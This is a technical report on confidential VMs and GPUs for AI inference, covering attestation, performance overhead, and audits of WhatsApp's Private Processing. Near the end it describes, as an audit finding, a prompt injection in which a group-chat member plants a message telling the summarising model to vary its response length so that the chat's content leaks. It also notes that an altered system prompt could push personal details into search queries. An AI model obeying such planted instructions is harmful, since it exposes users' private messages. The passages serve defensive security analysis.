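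Even after publication, the company could prepare a second image with logging on and serve it to one user. That user would see a valid report with an unfamiliar hash, and might accept it if the company's app marked it as trusted. If users' software accepts only measurements that appear in a public log, the company cannot serve the second image without listing it publicly. The company can add entries to the log but cannot quietly remove them. The log is usually a hash tree, in which each hash covers the two below it and a single root covers every entry. Proving that an entry is in a log of one million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, so a phone could check the proof for every connection.

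The image with logging turned on would then be visible to everyone in the public log. Somebody still has to look for it and examine the software behind each new hash. The log's operator could also show one version to the victim and another to the public, so independent parties need to compare the roots they see. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests on Apple's servers, includes software transparency of this general kind.

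### What a test on Google Cloud could verify

CENSUS tried to check a complete machine in April 2025, using early-access Google Cloud servers with 4th-generation Xeon processors, H100 GPUs and an Ubuntu 24.04 image. Attestation worked for the processor and the GPU, but some measurements led back to software that nobody outside the vendor could inspect or rebuild.

| Component | What CENSUS could confirm | What it could not |
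| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel's Quoting Enclave | A build from Intel's source matched the signed version | |
| TDX module | Its measurement appeared in the quote | Which source code produced it; the field for its signer was empty |
| VM firmware | Google's tool reproduced the launch measurement | What the firmware does, because Google published a signed binary without source code |
| Operating system | One runtime register exactly matched a value calculated in advance | Another register, which the team did not calculate |
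| GPU | NVIDIA's service accepted the report | Whether the driver was genuine, from the GPU report alone |

Intel told CENSUS that the signer field is normally empty when Intel signs the module itself. The team could still compare the module's hash with Intel's value, but it found no official way to reproduce that hash by rebuilding the module. The company would face the same limits with the firmware. It could refuse every version except the one it had approved, but it would not know whether that version contained a flaw or a backdoor.

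Intel's composite attestation did not work on these servers because of compatibility problems, so CENSUS combined the two checks manually using the certificate method described earlier. Intel's June 2026 documentation lists support for some cloud providers without naming them, so a customer should test the combined check on the exact server type it plans to rent.

In the test, NVIDIA driver 565, newer than the 550 release in the deployment guide, crashed the VM's kernel. A key server with 565 as its minimum driver version would have kept the company's model offline.

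## What protection costs in speed and money

The company's key server checks the machine only when it starts, but the other protections slow the model for as long as it runs. Measured losses range from almost nothing to about 40% of throughput, the number of tokens a server produces per second. The loss depends mostly on how often a workload sends data out of the processor or the GPU, because most of the protection work happens then.

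### Where the time goes

Memory encryption slightly delays the processor whenever it needs data that is not in its caches. Misono and colleagues measured about 16 extra nanoseconds per random read under both SEV-SNP and TDX.

Exits to the hypervisor slow down more. In the same tests, a simple call from an ordinary VM took 1.1 microseconds on the AMD machine and 1.8 on the Intel machine. The same call from a confidential VM took 3.9 microseconds under SEV-SNP and 12.1 under TDX, probably because the TDX module has to run on the way out and back.

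Traffic to the GPU goes through encrypted staging buffers. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the effect on speed using a TDX server with eight B200 GPUs. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. Starting a function on the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without, because the command crosses an encrypted channel. Large protected transfers ran at about 10 GB/s, because only about one processor core at a time does the encryption for each GPU.

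Encrypted traffic between GPUs is the remaining source of delay. Asad and Grunseid found that NVLink encryption reduced bandwidth by 11 to 18%, depending on how the GPUs copied the data. A short write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds with encryption and 3.7 without it.

Protection barely slows computation inside the GPU, because the weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. *CloakLM* (2026) confirms this for both Hopper and Blackwell. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran large matrix multiplications, which make up most of a language model's work, on a B300 at 99.8% of the unprotected speed. In a separate test, GPU memory speed fell by about 9%. Yin and Wang work for Phala, the company behind dstack, so they also have a commercial interest in the results.

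### SEV-SNP and TDX by operation

Misono and colleagues tested SEV-SNP on a 4th-generation EPYC server and TDX on a 5th-generation Xeon server, comparing each confidential VM with an ordinary VM on the same machine. Intel supplied the TDX machine and approved the results for publication.

| Operation | SEV-SNP | TDX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Booting a VM with 64 GB of memory | 4.5 s rises to 9.2 or 15.0 s, depending on the Linux version | 3.2 s rises to 15.9 s |
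| Instructions that exit to the hypervisor, average | 240% slower | 472% slower |
| First use of 32 GB of memory | 59% slower | 92% slower |
| Suite of memory benchmarks | 7.3% slower | 4.1% slower |
| BERT, a small language model, on the largest VM | 16% lower throughput | 18% lower throughput |
| Heavy network traffic (TCP) | 21% lower throughput | 60% lower throughput |
| Small disk reads and writes | 16 microseconds longer | 54 microseconds longer |
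| Producing a signed report | 6.2 milliseconds | 2.8 milliseconds |

The percentages measure the slowdown relative to an ordinary VM on the same machine, so they don't show which processor is faster. In the network test, an ordinary VM reached 302 gigabits per second on the Intel machine and 91 on the AMD machine. The TDX guest lost 60% of its speed but still moved more data than the SEV-SNP guest, at 120 gigabits per second compared with 72.

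The delays at boot and on first use of memory occur once per start, because the guest accepts each page only once. A second program that used the same memory ran within 5% of normal speed.

The BERT result has a different cause. The program's threads often wait for each other, and each wait puts a virtual processor to sleep, which causes an exit. Under TDX the guest made almost 100,000 calls to the host per second. When Misono and colleagues made idle virtual processors spin instead of sleep, the performance loss fell to 2.3% under SEV-SNP and 4.3% under TDX. Spinning keeps the processor cores fully busy, but this adds no rental cost for a company that rents the whole server.

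### Running a model without a GPU

A small model can run on the processor alone, inside a confidential VM, which avoids the staging buffers. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues tested this at ETH Zurich in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), with Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 5th-generation Xeon processors with AMX, Intel's built-in units for matrix arithmetic. Intel supported the work and provided hardware.

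On a single processor, TDX reduced throughput by 5.5 to 10.7% compared with running directly on the machine. An ordinary virtual machine reduced it by 1.8 to 5.4%, so virtualization accounts for part of the TDX loss. Across two processors, the TDX loss rose to between 12 and 24%. The hardware encrypts traffic between the processors, and the TDX software did not follow settings for which processor's memory to use. The 70-billion-parameter model did not fit in one processor's memory, and on two it took longer than 200 milliseconds per token, the researchers' limit for keeping up with a human reader.

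Larger batches, in which the model answers several requests together, reduced the loss. With 8-bit weights, the loss fell from 9–11% to 6% or less at a batch size of 64, because the processor spent more of its time computing and less moving data.

Chrapek and colleagues also compared the cost of generating a million tokens with the 7-billion-parameter model on a confidential H100 GPU and on CPUs, using Google Cloud's spot prices (discounted rates for spare capacity) for the CPUs. The GPU was much faster but cost up to twice as much per token when it handled one request at a time. At a batch size of 128, the two cost the same. Longer prompts also favored the GPU. With batches of four, it cost 86% more per token than the CPUs at one prompt length and 10% less when the prompt was twice as long. These results are for one small model at 2025 prices, so a company should repeat the calculation with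 current prices.

*Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment* (Dong and Wang, 2025) gives a rough idea of the speed difference between a TDX guest and an unprotected GPU. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model produced 6.4 tokens per second in the guest and 117 on the GPU. The paper's figures for how much TDX itself slows a model are unreliable, because the smallest model ran more than twice as fast inside TDX as outside it, which suggests that the two set-ups differed in more than protection.

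The processor is a reasonable choice for the company's 3-billion-parameter filter if traffic is light and prompts are short. Running the filter there would also keep it inside a confidential VM without a second GPU. The 70-billion-parameter model needs GPUs.

### One H100, three sets of results

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on an H100, one request at a time. Turning on confidential computing reduced throughput from 132 to 123 tokens per second, about 7%. With the 70-billion-parameter version, the loss was close to zero.

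Chrapek and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a rented H100 at Microsoft Azure, using vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. Protection reduced speed by 4.4 to 7.5%, and the loss shrank as batches and prompts grew. The researchers expected Blackwell GPUs to lose more because they believed these encrypt their main memory, but *CloakLM* and the B300 measurements suggest otherwise.

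Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured larger losses on Google Cloud. The three work at Anonym, which is part of Mozilla. They sent a fixed stream of requests to two models:

| | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests sent per second | 10 | 5 |
| Tokens per second, unprotected | 1,459 | 994 |
| Tokens per second, protected | 1,239 | 820 |
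| Throughput loss | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Extra hardware needed to match the unprotected speed | 17.7% | 21.1% |
| Increase in the wait for the first token | 21.8% | 27.8% |

The paper calls the 17.7% and 21.1% figures drops in throughput, but it divides the difference between the protected and unprotected speeds by the protected speed. The figures are better read as the extra capacity a company would have to buy.

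The waiting times are a poor guide to delays in an ordinary service, because the test overloaded the GPU. In a separate test, the unprotected GPU finished at most about 1.5 Mistral requests per second, so when requests arrived at 10 per second, most must have spent their time in a queue.

That separate test held the number of simultaneous requests fixed at each step, then raised it. Mistral's throughput levelled off at 80 to 100 requests with or without protection. Qwen3's levelled off at 32 with protection and about 40 without. At 32 requests, Qwen3's median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 without, because only the protected server had reached its limit. Tests at low load would not reveal this delay. Wang and colleagues advise starting with 15 to 25% extra capacity, then measuring the load at which each model's throughput stops rising.

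The paper includes no measurements of transfers or GPU activity, so it cannot show what caused the losses. The studies of Blackwell GPUs did examine the causes.

### Why stock software can lose a third of its speed

A language model produces each token in one step, and each step needs many separate commands to the GPU. If a step takes time t without protection and includes n commands that each take c longer with it, the throughput loss is

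loss = n·c / (t + n·c)

Asad and Grunseid tested this with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in vLLM on one B200, with a batch of eight. Without protection, a step took 4.5 milliseconds and issued about 185 commands. Protection adds 12 microseconds per command, or 2.2 milliseconds per step, which implies a 33% loss of throughput. Measured throughput also fell by 33%, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. If a larger batch stretched the step to 20 milliseconds, the same 2.2 milliseconds would reduce throughput by only 10%.

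Software can also reduce n, because CUDA can record a series of commands as a graph and replay it with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.4 times as long without a graph and 4% longer with one. Real serving programs usually break the graph at every attention layer (the part of the model that relates tokens to each other), so many commands remain.

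Copies back to the processor cause a separate delay. Serving software normally copies out the latest tokens while the GPU starts its next step, but GPU-CC makes the software wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 34 to 39% with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on an unmodified version of SGLang, another serving program. They attribute most of the loss to this wait.

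NVIDIA's patches for SGLang move the copy to a separate thread. With them, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with compressed weights lost less than 1% on one B200 as the number of requests varied, and at most 6.5% across ten combinations of prompt and answer length. Part of that improvement comes from the larger model, whose steps take longer, but the patches also cut the time per token in a single-GPU test from 8.7 to 5.6 milliseconds, the same as without protection.

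Yin and Wang found the same problem in vLLM on a B300. With the default settings, protection cut the throughput of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from 4,522 to 3,550 tokens per second. Turning off overlapping copies with a single option raised this to 4,104. The remaining 9% loss is mostly due to the lack of overlap, since the unprotected server reached only 4,153 with the same option. Most of their figures come from single runs, so they are better evidence for large effects than for differences of a few percent.

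In the unpatched test with 64 simultaneous requests, the protected GPU used about 29% more energy per token. It drew 543 watts instead of 687, but its token output fell by a larger proportion. Asad and Grunseid say that protection does not affect energy use, because a waiting GPU draws less power, but this reasoning holds only for power, not for energy per token.

### Several GPUs

When a model runs across several Blackwell GPUs, NVLink encryption slows the exchange of intermediate results at every step. Asad and Grunseid measured this with MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 6 billion of its 229 billion parameters for each token. With patched software, 32 simultaneous requests and answers of 2,048 tokens, the speed loss was about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. The four GPUs delivered 94% of the speed of eight.

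Answer length affected the loss more than any other factor tested. The GPUs exchange far more data while processing the prompt than while producing each token of the answer. The loss was 14.4% with 256-token answers and fell steadily as answers grew longer. The headline figure of 1 to 3% therefore applies to long answers, and a service that returns short summaries of long documents would probably see a larger loss.

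Training involves heavier exchanges. Protection lengthened each training step on eight GPUs by 11 to 13% with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, it lengthened the step by 24% for a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token).

NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B, another mixture-of-experts model, on a B300 server with patched software. Protection reduced performance by 1.0 to 7.5% across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of requests, with an average loss of 3.9%. The company advertises "up to" 98% of unprotected performance, which describes the better results. NVIDIA sells the hardware, but its figures are similar to those from Asad and Grunseid.

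Spreading a model over several VMs is much slower when the VMs are confidential. Chrapek and colleagues report about 3 GB/s between H100 VMs with protection and 40 GB/s without, because protected data has to pass through the CPU.

### How the figures fit together

| Study | Hardware | Model and software | Throughput loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 3.1 8B, one request at a time | 7% |
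| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B, vLLM | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral 7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, overloaded | 15% and 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Four models, vLLM with default settings | 13–28% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang, long answers | 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, patched SGLang | 1–7.5% |

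The formula explains most of the spread. A faster GPU shortens t but not c, so the same delay takes up a larger share of each step. Unpatched Blackwell servers therefore lose more than H100 servers, even though their GPUs compute at full speed.

A larger batch can raise or lower the performance loss. On one GPU, it lengthens the step, so the fixed delay takes up a smaller share of the time. On several GPUs, it also increases encrypted traffic, and in the MiniMax test the loss rose from about zero with up to eight simultaneous requests to 5.4% with 64.

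Findings on model size also appear to conflict, since Zhu and colleagues found smaller losses for larger models and Wang and colleagues found the opposite. The likely reason is that the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than Mistral. Losses depend on the amount of computing per step, not the size of the weights file. Yin and Wang's results fit this explanation, with losses of 25 to 28% for mixture-of-experts models and 13 to 14% for dense ones.

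Lost throughput costs money because the company needs more servers for the same traffic. To match ten unprotected servers, it would need 11 at a 3% loss, 12 at 15% and 16 at 35%. The company's 70-billion-parameter dense model most resembles the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that lost about 1%, although that model had compressed weights and ran on one GPU. With patched software and eight GPUs, a loss of a few percent is a sensible estimate for long answers. With default settings, the company could pay for several servers it does not need.

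### Loading 140 GB of weights

The weights cross from the processor to the GPUs each time the server starts. Yin and Wang measured this transfer on a B300 at 55.5 GB/s without protection and 11.3 GB/s with it. Several processes working in parallel raised the protected speed to 34.2 GB/s, because each one gets its own secure channels. If the company loads its GPUs one after another, the times are:

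| Transfer | Speed | Time for 140 GB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unprotected | 55.5 GB/s | 2.5 seconds |
| Protected, one process | 11.3 GB/s | 12.4 seconds |
| Protected, several processes | 34.2 GB/s | 4.1 seconds |

Yin and Wang got similar speeds on an H200, at 55.3 GB/s without protection and 10.0 GB/s with it. Asad and Grunseid report about 10 GB/s for the B200 in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another. At the slower speed, the transfer would take 40 seconds.

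Loading all eight GPUs at once would be faster. Each GPU needs only 17.5 GB, which takes 1.6 seconds at 11.3 GB/s if the processor can encrypt eight streams at the same time. The disk would then be the limit, because the faster of the two drives that Misono and colleagues used reads at most 14 GB/s and would need 10 seconds for the whole file.

Loading software can be far slower than the link. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB (63 GB) model into a protected B300 with vLLM's default method. At that rate, the company's 140 GB of weights would take over ten minutes. A loader that kept a pool of secure channels ready loaded the same model in 8.4 seconds, and at that rate 140 GB would take about 19 seconds. Yin and Wang do not report how long the default method takes without protection, so GPU-CC may cause only part of the delay.

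The weights stay on the GPUs once loaded, so this delay occurs only when the company restarts the service. It recurs whenever a service swaps models or moves users' conversation data between the processor and the GPU. In one such test, Yin and Wang saw the wait for the first token rise from 405 to 935 milliseconds.

### The price of a slice and of a TPM

MIG encrypts nothing, so it adds none of these delays. However, the company pays for a fixed seventh of the GPU's compute units, whether or not its filter is using them. If the filter is busy for one hour in four, those units sit idle for the other three, whereas with time-slicing another customer's program could use the free time. The filter also cannot use spare capacity from other partitions when it is busy.

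A MIG slice is much cheaper than a whole GPU. Chrapek and colleagues put the price of an H100 NVL at about $30,000, so a seventh of one is about $4,300 of hardware. GPU-CC does not work with MIG, so its users cannot make this saving. It also excludes older, cheaper GPUs such as the A100, as Chrapek and colleagues note.

A TPM has almost no effect on speed, because it works mainly while the machine boots, and prompts and weights never pass through it. The main expense is staff time for resealing the disk key after updates.

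### Patching and debugging

Some security updates need a restart, which is slow for a protected model because the VM has to boot, pass attestation and load the weights again. The company also has to approve new measurements beforehand. A company with ten servers could patch one at a time and lose a tenth of its capacity for a few minutes, but a company with a single eight-GPU server has to accept an outage or pay for a second server.

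Performance fixes also take work. Asad and Grunseid found that the patch for overlapping copies was not yet standard in the serving programs they tested. The company would have to maintain a modified version or wait for the patch to become standard, and a later update could undo its settings without an error message.

Finding the cause of a slowdown is harder with GPU-CC on. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, still runs but stops tracing GPU functions, because the trace could reveal protected data. The GPU's usual timers can also return negative durations. Some libraries time several versions of a function and keep the fastest, so with these timers they may choose a slow one. NVIDIA's patches switch these libraries to a different clock.

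To time individual commands, Asad and Grunseid had to turn on the GPU's debug mode. This mode slows the GPU, and key servers should reject it on any machine that holds real weights. Engineers therefore have to reproduce a fault on a separate machine with test data, and a fault that appears only with customers' real prompts may be very hard to find.

An early run by Asad and Grunseid showed a 16% performance loss from protection on a workload that really loses 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. They now reboot before every measurement, and a company comparing protected and unprotected servers should do the same before deciding how many to buy.

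## How AI services combine these technologies

Some companies already accept these drawbacks in widely used services. Meta runs confidential VMs and GPUs to keep WhatsApp messages secret from its own staff. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure rent similar machines to customers who want to hide their data from the cloud provider.

### Summarising WhatsApp messages

WhatsApp encrypts messages between users' phones, so Meta's servers cannot read them. But some features, such as summaries of unread messages, need a language model too large for a phone. Meta built a service called Private Processing to run these models on its own servers without seeing the messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), which the company revised in October 2026, describes how a request travels:

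1. The phone obtains a token that proves it is running a genuine copy of WhatsApp. Meta issues the token but cannot later tell which user it belongs to.
2. The phone sends its request through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay hides the phone's internet address from Meta and cannot read the request.
3. Meta's gateway checks the token and picks a confidential VM.
4. The VM generates a key pair and sends the phone a certificate that contains an SEV-SNP report. The report covers the public key and a random value from the phone.
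5. The phone checks the report against AMD's certificates, a minimum firmware version and a log of approved software that Cloudflare maintains. It sends the messages only if every check passes.
6. The VM forwards the messages to other confidential VMs, which run the models on H100 GPUs. The summary returns to the phone, and the VMs keep no copy.

The token and the relay stop Meta from identifying individual users. Otherwise, an insider could break into one VM and route a chosen user's requests to it. Without knowing who is asking, the insider would have to compromise much of the service to have a good chance of intercepting that user's messages. Some features switch to a direct connection once the gateway has picked a VM, which can reveal the user's IP address to Meta. For these features, Meta relies on picking machines at random and limiting retries.

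The phone relies on the VM to check the GPU. At boot, the VM compares the GPU's report with NVIDIA's reference values, accepts only startup firmware versions that Meta has hard-coded, and shuts down if anything differs. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes each model as running on its own machine with its own GPU. The service does not share GPUs through MIG, so leaks between MIG instances do not arise.

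### What researchers can inspect

Meta sends a hash of each component to Cloudflare's log, and the phone rejects a VM if a required component is missing. Researchers can examine only some of what those hashes stand for:

| Component | Open to researchers? |
| --- | --- |
| VM images and programs | Yes, for researchers whom Meta considers eligible; embargoed security fixes can delay release, typically by up to 90 days |
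| List of withdrawn components | Yes |
| Identities of approved processors | Yes |
| Models | No, only the hash |
| System prompts, the standing instructions to a model | No, only the hash |

This log gives weaker guarantees than the hash tree described earlier. Meta calls it a simple log that a third party maintains, so researchers have to trust that Cloudflare's list is complete. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Cloudflare and Fastly have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. The main deterrent against helping Meta cheat would be the risk to their reputations.

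The WhatsApp app performs all of these checks, and its source code is not public either. Researchers can reverse-engineer the app, but that takes a lot of work, and Meta regularly releases new versions. Users can also turn on a report that records what their phone sent and the attestation evidence it received. The report helps users find mistakes, but it would not expose an app designed to deceive them.

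### What the auditors found

Meta hired two security companies to review the service. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, describe the review by Trail of Bits, which found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones open. Five of the serious flaws show how a service can undermine sound hardware:

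| Flaw | What it allowed | Meta's fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The VM loaded environment variables (settings for programs) that the measurement did not cover | An insider could make the VM load malicious code while its report still matched | The VM accepts only certain variables, with short values and safe characters |
| The measurement left out ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware is present | The host could invent a device with access to the VM's memory | The bootloader compares the table with a hash in the launch measurement |
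| The phone believed the firmware version stated in the report | Compromised old firmware could claim to be up to date | The phone checks the version against AMD's certificate |
| The report contained no fresh value from the phone | An attacker who stole one TLS key could reuse its report indefinitely | The report includes the phone's random value |
| The VMs that ran the models did not check the GPU's attestation | The host could have attached a GPU without protection | The VM checks the GPU at boot |

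All five were in Meta's own software and configuration. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) predicts that other deployments will probably have the same flaws. In the review by NCC Group, Bakos Lang and colleagues found 21 issues, of which Meta fixed 16. One would have let the hypervisor attach extra network cards to the VM, through which private data could leak. Another would have let an attacker keep using an old image with known vulnerabilities.

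The fix for reused attestation reports does not fully solve the problem with attested TLS, and Trail of Bits now recommends tying the report to the TLS handshake.

Two of the partial fixes matter more to outsiders. Researchers still cannot rebuild the VM images exactly from public source code, so they have to study the compiled programs. Meta records each server's processor identity when it enrols the server, so it can notice a later change. Hess and colleagues explain that this does not prove that nobody tampered with the chip before enrolment.

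Firmware updates create another gap because the minimum version the phone accepts is built into the WhatsApp app. After AMD fixes a flaw, Meta has to raise that minimum in a new version of the app. Until a user installs it, the phone would presumably still accept a server with the old firmware. Meta can patch its own servers quickly, but the check is meant for users who do not want to rely on Meta's word.

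### Renting a confidential GPU

Private Processing protects users from the company that built the service. Cloud products protect the company renting the machine, and it decides which software to approve. The main machines available from Google Cloud and Azure are:

| Machine | Processor protection | GPU | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Cloud A3 High | Intel TDX | One H100 | Generally available |
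| Google Cloud G4 | AMD SEV | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Preview |
| Azure NCCads H100 v5 | AMD SEV-SNP | One H100 NVL with 94 GB | Available |

The G4 row comes from Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, which specifies SEV, not SEV-SNP. Plain SEV has no Reverse Map Table, so it would not stop the page swap described earlier. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) recommends the G4 for sensitive models and private prompts. The G4 makes casual snooping harder, but a customer worried about a rogue administrator would be better off with the A3 or Azure machine.

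Google offers SEV-SNP on machines without GPUs, but Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists it only for Milan processors. A customer who refuses Milan because its root seed has been extracted would therefore have to use TDX on Google Cloud.

Customers can rent Google's A3 machine only as a spot machine, which Google can take back, or through flex-start, which runs for at most seven days. Google also cannot move these VMs to another server during maintenance, so it stops them. These limits may be acceptable for a batch job, but a public service would need spare machines to cover the restarts.

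None of these machines can hold the company's 140 GB model. Compressing the weights to 8 bits each would reduce them to 70 GB. If GPU-CC can protect about 90% of the GPU's memory, Azure's card would have roughly 15 GB left for users' conversations, while an 80 GB H100 would have about 2 GB. At 4 bits, the weights would take up 35 GB and fit on either card. Google does not support clusters of confidential GPU machines, so the company could not split the model across several VMs there. To split it across GPUs, the company would have to find a provider that offers confidential eight-GPU servers or buy its own.

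Google has released open-source software that protects prompts on the way to the model by letting a user's app open an attested connection to the server program inside the VM. This keeps Google from reading the prompts, but the company renting the VM could still log them. That company's users would need the kind of public record that Meta offers to rule that out.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute began on Apple's own servers, with Apple as both chip maker and operator. Lugani and Narjala announced in June 2026 that Google was helping Apple extend it to Google Cloud, using TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, Google's Titan security chip and host software that the two companies are publishing as open source. In that version, users would depend on Intel, NVIDIA and Google as well as Apple.

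### Prompts and weights need different protection

Confidential VMs and GPUs can protect both prompts and weights, but a break-in has different consequences for each. Suppose an attacker controls one of a service's 1,000 identical servers for a day. If the service spreads requests evenly, the attacker sees about a thousandth of that day's prompts, but the server also holds a complete copy of the model. Anonymous routing limits the loss of prompts but doesn't protect the weights.

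The party that approves the machine also differs. A user's phone checks the machine before sending a prompt, so the list of approved software has to be public for the check to mean much. When a company protects its weights, its own key server checks the machine before releasing them. Only the company needs to know which measurements the server accepts, so it doesn't have to publish its software images, which makes the job easier.

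How well this works for weights depends on who runs the servers.

**The owner runs the service.** Meta lists users' messages as the main asset that Private Processing protects. The VM checks that the host has supplied the right model file, but this check does not hide the file from the host. An owner who also wanted to keep weights from its own administrators would need a key server like the one in the running example. It should also require people from separate teams to approve changes to the key server's list of measurements. Meta already requires several people to review its VM image builds.

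Confidential VMs fit best when the owner rents servers from a cloud provider, as in the running example. If the owner runs the key server itself, the provider cannot approve an altered image.

**The owner installs the model at a client's site.** The company in the earlier example could avoid giving the bank access to the memory bus if both used Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service for organisations that want to combine sensitive data without showing it to each other. Google designed it so that the program's operator cannot read the data, and it now supports H100 GPUs. The company could release the decryption key for its weights only to an approved program, and the bank could send its prompts to the same program. Neither would have access to the server. But the bank's data would leave its building, which the bank may have wanted to avoid by running the model itself.

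Meta's published plans mostly concern protecting prompts. In its replies to Hess and colleagues, Meta said it was working towards more reproducible builds, cryptographic proof that each server belongs to Meta, and encryption that would resist future quantum computers. These were still plans when the auditors finished in August 2025. In its 2026 description, Meta still says it is evaluating hardware that encrypts the NVLink connections between GPUs.

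### Bugs inside the protected VM

Each of Meta's VMs serves many users, so a malicious request that exploited the model server could expose other people's messages. Meta runs its programs in containers that restrict what the programs can access, and has removed the VMs' ordinary network interfaces.

It also stopped using a model file format that can run hidden code when a program opens the file. With that format, a model file from outside could be a way into the VM.

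Hess and colleagues ran a tool that looks for places where the guest's kernel accepts data from the host, and it flagged a driver for a PCIe switch chip that the VM did not appear to need. A hostile hypervisor could have presented a fake version of that chip to the VM and used it to attack the driver. Removing the driver does no harm, but finding every such driver is slow, and each kernel update can add more.

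Meta also kept a version of the OpenSSL library with a known low-severity flaw, because the newest version slowed the service too much. Meta saw no practical way to exploit the flaw. That may be right, but the auditors point out that side channels matter more in a confidential VM, where the host may be the attacker, than on Meta's ordinary servers.

### Logs and web searches

Engineers cannot log in to Meta's confidential VMs, so the VMs export selected logs to give them the information they need to repair the service. A line of text leaves only if it matches an approved pattern, and the patterns are part of the measured image. Before the VM creates its TLS keys, however, it can export anything. No messages have arrived by then, so this exception is reasonable as long as the VM never returns to that state.

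Meta does not filter numerical counters before export because it considers them free of user data. But a count of rejected summaries, unlike a count of requests, would reveal something about what people were writing, so service owners have to review each counter before exporting it.

By design, the model can send unencrypted search queries to Meta when it needs current information, and Meta passes them to a search engine. Meta does not attach the user's identity and limits each prompt to five queries of up to 100 characters. That still allows 500 characters, enough for a name, an address and a medical complaint. Users can see the queries and can turn web search off.

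### Staff who can publish new software

An insider who cannot read the VM's memory may still be able to approve a different VM. Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that users have to trust Meta to guard its signing keys and not to put malicious behaviour into software it does not publish. The public log would show that there was a new image, but if Meta withheld that image because of an embargo, researchers might wait months to examine it.

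The private system prompts are a particular weakness because they help determine how much of a conversation the model puts into a search query. In principle, an altered prompt could tell the model to include as many personal details as possible. The log would show a new hash, but researchers could not read the new instruction and would have to detect the change from the queries themselves. Publishing the system prompts, or at least the one that controls searches, would fix this without exposing the weights.

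### Sizes and timing

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its approximate length, so anyone who can watch the traffic can estimate the length of each summary. The length alone reveals little, since most summaries are a few sentences long.

Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that a participant in a group chat could plant a message instructing the model to vary the length of its response according to what the chat contains. The message might ask for a single word if the chat mentions a certain company, and for a long paragraph otherwise. An observer on the network could then learn whether the company came up without decrypting anything. The attacker would need to be in the chat and also see the traffic. Fastly's relay makes it harder to connect a response to a person.

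The standard defence is padding. If the service rounded every response up to a multiple of 1,000 bytes, summaries of 300 and 900 bytes would look the same, but a very long one would still stand out. Hess and colleagues reported that the service did not mask the size of its output. Meta agreed that the effect was small and left the issue open.

A malicious host may also learn something about the words in a message from the processor's caches. Before a model reads a message, software splits the text into tokens by looking up pieces of it in a table, and which parts of the table it reads depends on the text. Hess and colleagues rated this issue as informational and did not demonstrate an attack. Meta said it would follow the research. Reading the table in the same pattern for every message would remove the signal but would be slower.
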